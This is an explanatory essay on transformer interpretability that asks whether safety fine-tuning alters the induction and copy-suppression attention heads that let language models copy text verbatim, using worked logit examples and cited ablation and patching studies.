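# Does safety fine-tuning change the circuits that copy text from context?

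## The question and the concepts it rests on

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A user can paste a page into the prompt and get it back word for word. Researchers have traced much of this copying ability to particular attention heads, components that learn to copy while the model is trained to predict ordinary text. Developers later train the model further, and part of that training, called safety fine-tuning, teaches it to decline certain requests. A model that is able to copy any letter may then decline to copy an insulting one. The question is whether safety fine-tuning changed the copying components or only how the rest of the model uses their output.

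The hypothesis is that refusal training changes what a model generates but leaves the circuits that copy text verbatim intact. If so, a model that refuses to copy text may still be able to, and the refusal isn't evidence that it has lost the ability. Otherwise, safety training may be weakening an ability needed for harmless tasks, such as quoting a contract or editing code. No published study appears to have measured the attention heads that copy text immediately before and after refusal training alone, so most of the evidence is indirect. How much this evidence shows depends on what "intact" means, and defining that requires some knowledge of the network.

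### How a transformer produces the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer makes two additions to it. In the notation of a recent survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

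h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

The first addition comes from the attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. Only they move information from one position to another. For a current position i and the positions j up to and including it, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a head as

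a(i,j) = softmax over j of [ x(i) · W_QK · x(j)ᵀ / √d ]

output(i) = Σ over j of a(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV

Here x is the residual stream, d is the size of the head, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The first line is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The second contains the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. The two circuits are separable, and a copying head needs a QK circuit that finds the right token and an OV circuit that raises the score of whatever token the head attends to. In a one-layer, attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues judged from a summary statistic of the OV matrices that 10 of 12 heads were copying to a significant degree. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, appear only in models with at least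 two layers.

The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which transforms the vector at each position independently. MLP layers often retrieve facts, while attention moves information between positions.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with a direct contribution from every head and MLP layer. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 5 higher than another's, it gets 99.3 percent of their combined probability; if it is 0.5 higher, it gets 62 percent.

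### From base model to chat model

Pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, teaches the network to predict text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete example, since the Allen Institute for AI released every intermediate checkpoint and all the data. Its pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant.

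Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example dialogues. Preference training then makes it more likely to give the replies that people or other models prefer. In the older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns those preferences and scores the replies. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer, without a reward model. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule checks the answer, for instance in mathematics.

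Safety fine-tuning is spread across these stages rather than being a separate one. Refusal training is the part that teaches the model to decline requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI traditionally trained models to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones outright. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with a reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a partial answer or a refusal with alternatives can also score well.

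Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore measures the combined effect of many changes, and refusal training may be only a small part of them. In the Olmo 3 recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, the SFT stage has 2.1 million examples. CoCoNot, a dataset in the safety category, supplies 10,957 of them, about half a percent, and 2,203 of the 150,000 DPO pairs. The rest includes chat, mathematics, logic puzzles and precise instruction following, any of which could affect copying. The base model is also not a clean starting point, because the Olmo team deliberately put instruction data and thinking traces into the last part of base training.

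Measured safety also rises and falls across the training stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the share of unsafe answers across twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the share fell from 39.0 percent in the base model to 3.0 percent after instruction tuning, rose with DPO, and ended at 3.9 percent after reinforcement learning. One variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on general tasks was less safe than the base model. So a difference between two checkpoints may not come from what the later stage was meant to teach.

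Other studies have cleaner designs. Yuan and colleagues trained a pair of models that differed only in the style of safety training, though both had some. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) comes closer to the design needed to answer the copying question, because its experiments add safety fine-tuning to known checkpoints after removing replies that open with a refusal from the general instruction data. Nobody seems to have examined copying heads in such a pair.

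### Three senses in which training could reach a copying head

In the weakest sense, training changes a head if it changes the head's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning slightly changes nearly every weight in the network, so a change in this sense is almost guaranteed and not very informative. Different weights can also compute the same thing. The OV circuit is the product of two matrices, W_V and W_O. Multiplying W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse can change every individual weight, but it leaves the product, and therefore what the head writes, unchanged.

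Training changes a head's function when the head, given the same input as before, attends to different positions or writes a different output, and so has a different causal effect on the next token. This requires a change in weights, but many weight changes don't have this effect. One head may also serve several purposes, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take as a reason to doubt that heads are the right units of analysis. A copying head could therefore lose one of its other functions and still copy as before.

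Finally, training can change how a head affects the output without changing the function the head computes. Earlier layers can write something new into the residual stream, so that the same QK circuit receives a different vector and attends to a different position. Later components can also raise a competing token's logit so much that the head's contribution no longer determines which token the model predicts.

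A sensible reading of the hypothesis is that safety fine-tuning doesn't change what the copying circuits do, though it may change their weights slightly. If so, when a fine-tuned model declines to copy text, it is because fine-tuning changed how the model uses those circuits.

### The insulting letter

Suppose a user pastes a letter that begins "Dear Martin" and calls Martin a liar and a parasite, then asks for an exact copy. The first token of the reply could be "Dear", which starts the copy, or "Sorry", which starts a refusal. The numbers here are invented. Before refusal training, a copying head adds 6 to the logit of "Dear" and the rest of the network adds 1, for a total of 7. The logit of "Sorry" is 2, so the model copies the letter. It also copies a recipe that begins "Preheat", with a logit of 7 for "Preheat" and 2 for "Sorry".

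| What refusal training changed (invented logits) | Head's contribution to "Dear" | "Dear" | "Sorry" | Recipe: "Preheat" against "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 7 | 2 | 7 against 2 |
| Weights: the OV circuit is weaker on all text | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 against 2 |
| Function: the QK circuit avoids insulting text | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 against 2 |
| Use: earlier layers give the head a different input | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 7 against 2 |
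| Use: a later component outweighs the head | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7 against 2 |

A change to the head's weights can produce a refusal only if it changes the head's output, so for the weights row we assume a change that shrinks that output on all text. "Sorry" then scores slightly higher than the copied token, including when the text is the recipe. If refusals arose this way, safety training would damage verbatim copying everywhere, and a test on harmless text would immediately show the damage.

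In the function row, the damage is selective. The head still writes strongly when it attends to a token, but its QK circuit now steers attention away from tokens that look like part of an insult. The model can still copy a recipe, but it is likely to drop or alter abusive words when copying a court transcript or a quarrel in a novel.

The next row has the same logits throughout. Here the head itself is unchanged, but earlier layers have marked the request as one to decline, and the marked vector sends the head's attention elsewhere. Tests on the letter and the recipe alone can't distinguish this from a change of function. Giving the head the input it would have received before refusal training can distinguish them. If the head's contribution returns to 6, only its use had changed. If it stays at 0.5, the head itself is different.

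In the last row the head still adds its full 6, but a later component adds 8 to "Sorry". Without that component, "Dear" leads by 5 again. One candidate for the component is the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that makes a trained model refuse when present. The model still copies harmless text perfectly, unless the component responds to something that merely resembles an insult. The model then refuses needlessly rather than garbling the copy.

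### Ablation and activation patching

To tell these cases apart in a real network, researchers have to intervene on it. The simpler intervention is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and sees what the model can no longer do. If the model can't copy the recipe properly once a head is ablated, it needed that head for the task. Repeating the test before and after refusal training gives a first idea of whether the head's role has changed. But ablation removes everything the head does at once, so it doesn't show which of the head's functions mattered. Zeros may also put the network in a state that never occurs in normal operation. And a small effect does not prove that the head was doing nothing, because other heads may compensate. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case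 in which other heads made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts and three runs. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome"; the third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the shift. In the letter example, the second prompt might be the same request with a polite letter. Patching from the polite run into the insulting one tests whether a component is enough to restore copying, and patching the other way tests whether copying depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions can give different answers. If either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour,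 disrupting one changes nothing, while restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Patching also tests only what differs between the chosen prompts. An effect measured at one site may not hold after a change upstream, and refusal training may well make such changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves that patching one site at a time can miss such interactions in idealised cases. In a direct test on one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2 small, however, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62 percent of its typical size.

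Researchers can also patch between two checkpoints of the same model on the same prompt, which is roughly the test called for in the letter. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this for judgments about whether a text was AI-written and whether a negated statement was true. Post-training mostly changed how the model used its representations to answer, and changed the representations themselves less. This result resembles the copying hypothesis, although it involves neither copying nor refusal. For the authorship judgments, the weights responsible for the change were in the early layers, so a change in how a model uses a representation can begin far from the output.

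## How induction heads copy text

An induction head promotes the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. This rule works for any tokens, so the head can copy a letter, a serial number or gibberish. To apply the rule, the head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

### The circuit on four tokens

For example, if each word in the sequence "fig ladder moss fig" is one token and the model has reached the second "fig", it should follow the rule and predict "ladder".

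| Position | Token | Label from the previous-token head | Does the label match the current token, "fig"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fig | none | no |
| 2 | ladder | "fig" came before | yes |
| 3 | moss | "ladder" came before | no |
| 4 | fig | "moss" came before | no |

The previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, and its OV circuit adds a copy of that earlier token to the residual stream. The vector at position 2 then encodes both its own token, "ladder", and the previous token, "fig". The two stay distinct because the head writes the previous token in different directions from those that encode the current one.

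In a later layer, the QK circuit of the induction head compares the current token with these labels. Write e(t) for the vector of token t, and W_prev for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The part of the attention score that matters is then

score(i,j) ≈ e(t(i)) · W_QK · [ e(t(j−1)) · W_prev ]ᵀ / √d

In a trained induction head, this number is large when the token at position i is the same as the token just before position j. The token at position j itself doesn't affect the match. Suppose the matching position gets a raw score of 8 and every other position gets 0. The softmax then puts 99.9 percent of the head's attention on position 2. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the same scores would put only 75 percent on the match, so copying from a long document requires a QK circuit that produces a larger gap between the matching score and the others.

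The OV circuit then raises the logit of "ladder", the token at position 2. If the model outputs "ladder", that becomes the current token, the label at position 3 matches, and the head promotes "moss". Copying continues this way as long as each match is unambiguous. A word like "the" may have fifty different successors in one letter, and a head that matches a single token would spread its attention over all of them. Many induction heads avoid this by matching several preceding tokens at once.

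A single layer can't perform induction, because a head computes its score from the vectors at two positions, and without an earlier head neither vector contains information about the token before the attended one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head mix the key at a position (the vector that the QK circuit matches against) with the key at the previous position, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also learned induction.

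The textbook circuit is a simplification. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published alongside that work, replaced the attention of real heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. Perfect previous-token attention recovered 99 percent of what the previous-token head contributed. For the induction head, exact single-token matching (plus attention to the first token) recovered about 65 percent, and adding two-token matches raised this to about 75 percent. GPT-2 also seems to have a second way of building the circuit, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

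If the induction circuit only matches exact tokens, it can continue a copy but can't start one. When the reply to the insulting letter begins, the current token is part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in a first exchange "Dear" has never followed that marker. Some other component has to raise the probability of "Dear", perhaps one of the retrieval heads, which attend to the token the model is copying from a long context. Exact matching is possible only from the second token on, so a model that opens with "Sorry" has refused before the induction circuit could contribute much.

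### Two scores for a copying head

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Random tokens matter because a model could continue a familiar phrase from memory, but it can predict the repeat of a random sequence only by using the first occurrence.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compute it, under the name "induction score", on sequences of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again:

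prefix-matching score = average over i of the attention from the second copy of token i to the first copy of token i+1

A head that always attends to the right place scores 1. The copying score measures what the head writes once it attends somewhere, namely how far its output raises the logit of the attended token. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that this score agrees well with a quantity they could read off the weights, the sum of the OV circuit's eigenvalues λ divided by the sum of their absolute values:

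Σλ / Σ|λ|

A positive eigenvalue means that along some direction the head writes back more of what it reads. The ratio ranges from 1, when all the eigenvalues are positive and the head copies whatever it attends to, to −1, when all are negative and the head lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Some heads in the larger models match prefixes well but have negative copying scores, as one would expect from copy suppression.

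The two scores can also differ in less extreme ways. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another, which helped to translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Later layers probably need to process its output further before it becomes a word.

A fall in the prefix-matching score after refusal training would suggest a change in the QK circuit or in the previous-token heads that feed it, while a fall in the copying score would suggest a change in the OV circuit. Neither score measures how much the rest of the network relies on the head.

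### Early and abrupt formation

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads form suddenly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. For a large model, that is the first one or two percent of training, so the heads exist long before anyone trains the model to refuse. The transition is visible as a bump in the overall training loss.

In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A nat is the unit of loss, and a drop of 0.4 nats makes the right token about 1.5 times as probable.) The change also introduced a typical mistake. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley", and after the transition the models were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter"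 because they predicted "Dursley" again.

A much smaller system helps explain why the change is so abrupt. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label images using examples in the context, and held chosen activations fixed throughout training to see which components depended on others. They identified three subcircuits that develop smoothly, and the loss falls suddenly once these interact. One of the three carries the copied label to the output, a step that most earlier work had assumed was easy to learn.

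Olsson and colleagues went further and proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they defined as any improvement in prediction from earlier text. Their evidence is much stronger for small models than for large ones. In small attention-only models, they removed heads one at a time and found that nearly all of the improvement came from induction heads. For their full-scale models, which reached 13 billion parameters, they had no ablations and only 14 or 15 training snapshots each. The evidence there is mostly that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves, which a common cause could explain equally well. The narrower claim that these heads copy repeated text is better supported, since Olsson and colleagues identified them by their copying of repeated random sequences.

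### Copying by token and copying by meaning

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies two kinds of induction heads in language models. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, whatever the text means. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word or name. People similarly copy random letters one at a time but can copy a sentence in a familiar language a phrase at a time.

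To separate the two, they built prompts in which a string of random tokens leads up to a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". After a line break the random tokens appear again, and the model should continue with "w" and then "ax". A corrupted version of the prompt replaces the first half with fresh random tokens, so that there is nothing to copy. The researchers then ran the corrupted prompt with the output of a single head taken from the clean run, patched in at the last random token before "w". For a word c with tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the score of a head is

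concept copying = average over c of [ P(c₂ | patched) − P(c₂ | corrupted) ]

The choice of c₂ is what makes this work. At the patched position the next token is "w", and "ax" comes one step later. If the patch makes "ax" more likely, the head has probably carried information about the whole word. For token induction heads, a string r of random tokens takes the place of the word, and the score uses the very next token:

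token copying = average over r of [ P(r₁ | patched) − P(r₁ | corrupted) ]

A head might raise the probability of "ax" by copying lists of tokens in bulk. To check this, the researchers measured the effect on the second random token, r₂. The largest effects were at most a third the size of those for real names.

The study scored every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, all base models. The two scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and few heads ranked high on both. The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word, where models tend to store its meaning. But single heads have very small effects. The top concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of c₂ by only 0.0011 on average,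 and the second-highest head scored about a tenth of that. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the next experiment, which removes many heads together.

In that experiment, the model saw a numbered list of ten words and had to continue a second list that repeated, translated or otherwise transformed the first. The researchers replaced the outputs of the highest-ranking heads with their averages over ordinary text.

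| Heads ablated in Llama-2-7b | Copying nonsense tokens | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | fails | stays high | largely unaffected |
| Concept induction heads | largely unaffected | stays high | drops |

Copying nonsense depends on the token heads because there is no meaning to copy, while translation depends on the concept heads because the tokens have to change. English words can be copied by either route, so they survive the removal of either set of heads. Llama-3-8b gave similar results. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also hurt nonsense copying, and in Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also hurt translation, so the routes overlap more in some models than in others. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Pythia's two kinds of head may still be partly fused because it was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other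 models were trained on at least 2 trillion.

The task for English words only counted whether the first token of each word was right, so its row doesn't show whether models need token heads to copy whole sentences exactly. Llama-2-7b no longer copied a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire* exactly after 32 token induction heads, about 3 percent of its heads, were removed. The original opens "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", and the model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". It also kept the meaning of the rest but changed the order. With the same number of token heads removed, Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The other models also rewrote the code, but their versions were wrong. These are selected examples, with no measurement of how often this happens, and the number 32 was chosen with some care because removing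 many more heads stops the copying altogether.

Safety fine-tuning could in principle damage the token heads and spare the concept heads, or the reverse. If it weakened the token heads, a model asked for an exact copy of the insulting letter might produce a fluent paraphrase instead. A reader could easily mistake this partial loss of exact copying for tact. A test on serial numbers and random strings would tell the two explanations apart, because these contain nothing objectionable and a model with weakened token heads would still garble them. If training weakened the concept heads instead, the model could still copy the letter word for word but would have trouble translating it.

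Refusal training could considerably change how a model copies by meaning without changing its prefix-matching and copying scores. Those scores are measured on random tokens, which have no meaning for a concept head to copy, so a study that relied on them could wrongly conclude that copying is intact. All four models in this experiment are base models, so it doesn't show whether refusal training changes either kind of copying.

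### Function-vector heads

An induction head supplies the text to copy, but something else has to determine that the task is copying rather than translation or summary. Function-vector heads (FV heads) do this at least partly, because their output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. For example, if a prompt lists several words with their opposites, the output of these heads can make the model produce opposites in a new context that has no examples.

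Yin and Steinhardt identify them by damaging a prompt and checking which heads repair it. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer show a consistent task, and then replace the output of one head with its average output on intact prompts. For the correct answer y,

FV score = P(y | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(y | shuffled prompt)

Across 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, the top 2 percent of heads by FV score and the top 2 percent by induction score hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the two scores were correlated, and heads in each group typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. This correlation affects how ablations should be interpreted. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples, but in models above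 1 billion parameters, removing them while keeping the top FV heads had about as little effect as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

Olsson and colleagues were probably wrong to suggest that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, if in-context learning means picking up a task from examples. By their own measure, the drop in loss along a passage, induction heads still mattered more than function vector (FV) heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. The result on learning from examples is only weak evidence against the view that induction heads copy text, because those tasks required a new answer rather than repeating the prompt.

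In the Pythia models, induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and FV heads around step 16,000. Many FV heads begin with high induction scores that later decline, but the researchers never saw an FV head turn into an induction head. Individual heads can therefore change function during pretraining while the model as a whole continues to copy text. A head that copies in the base model may not keep doing so through every later stage of training.

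FV heads are easy to confuse with concept induction heads, and in both Llama models the same head ranks first on both scores. Feucht and colleagues separated their roles by patching between translation prompts. When they patched the concept heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about a child into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, the model output the Chinese word for "child", so the word changed but the language did not. Patching FV heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made the model output the word it was already translating, but in English instead of Russian. Refusal training could plausibly act on this kind of task signal without changing the heads that carry the content.

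### How many parts of the network take part

It would be convenient if a model had a handful of copying heads that one could measure before and after training. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows why a handful isn't enough. The test gives a model 128 random tokens and then the same 128 again, and measures how much the repetition helps:

induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

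In each of six models, Wang took the five heads that attended most strongly to the right token and replaced their outputs with averages. The share of the gain that disappeared ranged from 3.6 to 63.7 percent. Wang also removed a much larger group of heads, which an algorithm had selected by how strongly their weights connect them to one another. As a control, Wang removed the same number of random heads from outside the group.

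| Model | Heads in the model | Gain lost without the top five | Heads in the larger group | Gain lost without the group | Gain lost without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2-medium | 384 | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 720 | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 144 | 63.7% | 32 | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
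| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100 percent means the model did worse on the repeated block than on the first. The GPT-Neo row is nearly worthless as evidence because removing random heads does almost as much harm in that model, and the GPT-2-large row should be read with some caution for the same reason. In the other four models, removing random heads does clearly less harm. However, a group of 443 heads is hardly a circuit in the usual sense, and many of those heads surely have other functions.

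The low figures also understate how much the five heads contribute to exact copying. In GPT-2-medium, the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.20 to 0.62 nats without them. This lowered the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) from about 82 percent to about 54 percent, a large change when a text such as a contract must be copied without error. The rise counts as only 4.7 percent of the gain because the loss on the first block was so high, at about 12.6 nats.

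Redundancy explains much of the pattern. In GPT-2, one previous-token head has the strongest connection of its kind to all five induction heads, yet removing it reduced the gain by only 1.9 percent. Singh and colleagues also found redundancy in their two-layer models, where each induction head received input from several previous-token heads and each previous-token head fed several induction heads. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, to 98 percent. Accuracy was also 98 percent when they kept only that head and switched off every other head in its layer. A comparison of copying before and after safety fine-tuning would benefit from both tests, because training could weaken a main copying head while its backups keep the output the same.

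MLP layers contribute as well. Wang ranked individual MLP neurons by how strongly their output connects to the five induction heads. Removing the top 100 reduced the gain by less than 1 percent in both models tested. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7 percent of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5 percent in GPT-2 and 37.1 percent in Pythia-160m. For random sets of neurons, the reductions were 0.1 and 5.1 percent. The Pythia figure is harder to interpret because removing the top 1,000 also made the model much worse at ordinary text.

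Copying can fail even when a head's weights don't change. Wang identified two directions in the residual stream that carry mainly information about position, and deleted them at the input of every layer. In six models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, this removed 82 to 96 percent of the induction gain, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3 percent. The deletion also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fluent chat model can't have undergone a similar change on all inputs. A milder change that affects only requests the model has learned to decline would not show up in either head score, because both are measured on random tokens.

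## How copy-suppression heads hold copying back

A model may copy less because its copying heads have become weaker, or because other heads oppose them more strongly. Base models already contain heads that oppose copying, including the ones with negative copying scores that Olsson and colleagues found. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains in detail how one such head works, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small (layers are numbered 0 to 11). Its main function is copy suppression, lowering the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the context. If refusal training strengthened heads like this one, a model could stop copying an insulting letter even though its induction heads worked as before.

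### How "love" gives way to "war"

When GPT-2 Small is given the text "All's fair in love and", the layers before layer 10 copy "love" from the context and predict it as the next word. Researchers can observe this provisional prediction with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an earlier layer into logits as if that layer were the last. A copy-suppression head in layer 10 then uses its QK circuit to match the provisional prediction against the tokens in the context, so it attends to "love". Its OV circuit lowers the logit of "love".

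As an invented example, if "love" has a logit of 9 and "war" has 8, "war" gets 27 percent of their combined probability. If the head subtracts 3 from "love", "war" gets 88 percent. The head doesn't need to add anything to "war", which becomes the top prediction because it was already second. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the researchers' accompanying post, reports that the model predicts "love and love" when the head is ablated.

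The copy-suppression head matches the token the model is about to produce, whereas an induction head would match the current token, "and". The copy-suppression head therefore has an effect only once some other component has started to copy.

The proverb is fairly typical of the head's behavior. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5 percent of predictions in web text where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80 percent of the sample, a token from the context was one of the earlier layers' top ten predictions, one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

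### Evidence from the weights

The head's weights allow it to suppress copying for most tokens. Passing each token in the vocabulary through the OV circuit gives the change in every logit when the head attends to that token. For 84.70 percent of tokens, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall most. The exceptions are largely function words such as "of", "the" and "their". In the QK circuit, predicting a token makes the head attend more to that token than to any other for 95.72 percent of tokens. Both figures come from simplified inputs. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10 percent of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24 percent of the time.

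The head also suppresses close relatives of a word, such as "prison" when the context contains "prisons".

To estimate how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They kept its output only for the 5 percent of context tokens that the earlier layers predicted most strongly, and only the part that lowered the attended token's own score. They then calculated

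share explained = 1 − D(only the mechanism kept) / D(head ablated)

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered model's predictions are from the original ones. The result was 76.9 percent. The figure depends on the measure, however. Judged by the average change in loss it is 82 percent, but judged by the size of the change on each token, whether up or down, it is 45 percent. Parts of the procedure also recover more than half of the effect of many other heads. A stricter test, which rebuilt the head's attention only from the directions that encode the predicted tokens, recovered 25 percent, or 61 percent after the researchers included related words and fitted a correction for each token. Copy suppression is clearly the head's main function, but 76.9 percent is not a precise measure of how much of its behaviour we understand.

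### Why suppression helps, and when it forms

A model that copies too readily is overconfident because it gives high probability to repetitions that often don't occur. The training loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Most heads in GPT-2 Small make its predictions more confident, but this copy-suppression head spreads the probability more widely and reduces overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues caution that better calibration may be a side effect rather than the reason the head forms. The head also helps only on average, and it worsens the prediction on almost as many tokens as it improves.

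Another possibility is that suppression forms to correct copying that the model has already learned. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found that copying developed first in three Pythia models. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Early in training, the models preferred "John", the repeated name, and the smallest model chose correctly only 31.7 percent of the time. Some of its heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it put less than 1 percent of its attention on the second "John". A thousand training steps later, that head put 85 percent of its attention there.

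The researchers then put the final weights of this one head into the early model and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose to 68.7 percent, and to 89.3 and 81.0 percent in the two larger models. Changing a single head can therefore reverse a preference for copying without changing the weights of the copying heads. This result comes from pretraining and a narrow task, but it makes a similar change in refusal training plausible.

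### Self-repair

Copy suppression is also one cause of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation and can hide its effect. In GPT-2 Small, three heads do most of the copying of the correct name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their prediction of "Mary" activates the suppression heads, which lower its score, though not enough to change the answer. When the three copying heads are ablated, the suppression heads lower the score less, which offsets part of the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair on this task to two suppression heads. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which copy the name more strongly when the main heads don't.

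Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure the effect as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

Suppose the copying heads add 6 to the logit of "Mary" and the suppression heads subtract 2. Ablating the copying heads removes both effects, so the logit falls by 4 rather than 6. Self-repair is therefore −4 − (−6) = 2, and the ablation understates the copying heads' contribution by a third.

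This could mislead researchers comparing models before and after refusal training. If training left the copying heads unchanged but increased the suppression from 2 to 3, ablating the copying heads would lower the logit by 3 instead of 4. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the copying heads had become weaker, even though their direct contribution was still 6.

No standard correction can fix the problem, because self-repair varies too much. Rushing and Nanda found it in several model families on ordinary text, but for the same head it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's whole contribution on others. Possibly 30 percent of it comes from the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the divisor is smaller and the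 other contributions end up larger. Self-repair also occurs when suppression heads are removed. In GPT-2 Small, a second suppression head in layer 11 partly compensates when the one in layer 10 is missing, so a test of their role has to ablate both.

### Could refusal training strengthen copy suppression?

Fine-tuning can strengthen these heads. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the name-suppressing heads became stronger after fine-tuning on the name task and degraded after training designed to corrupt that task. The study didn't involve safety training, and there are good reasons to doubt that refusal works this way.

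One is that suppressing a copy doesn't produce a refusal. In the example of the insulting letter, "Dear" had a logit of 7 and "Sorry" had 2. Suppose "Here", as in "Here is the letter", has 4. If suppression lowers "Dear" by 6, the model outputs "Here" and can still write the letter after that. To get an apology, training must also raise "Sorry" above 4, and if it raises "Sorry" above 7, suppression is unnecessary.

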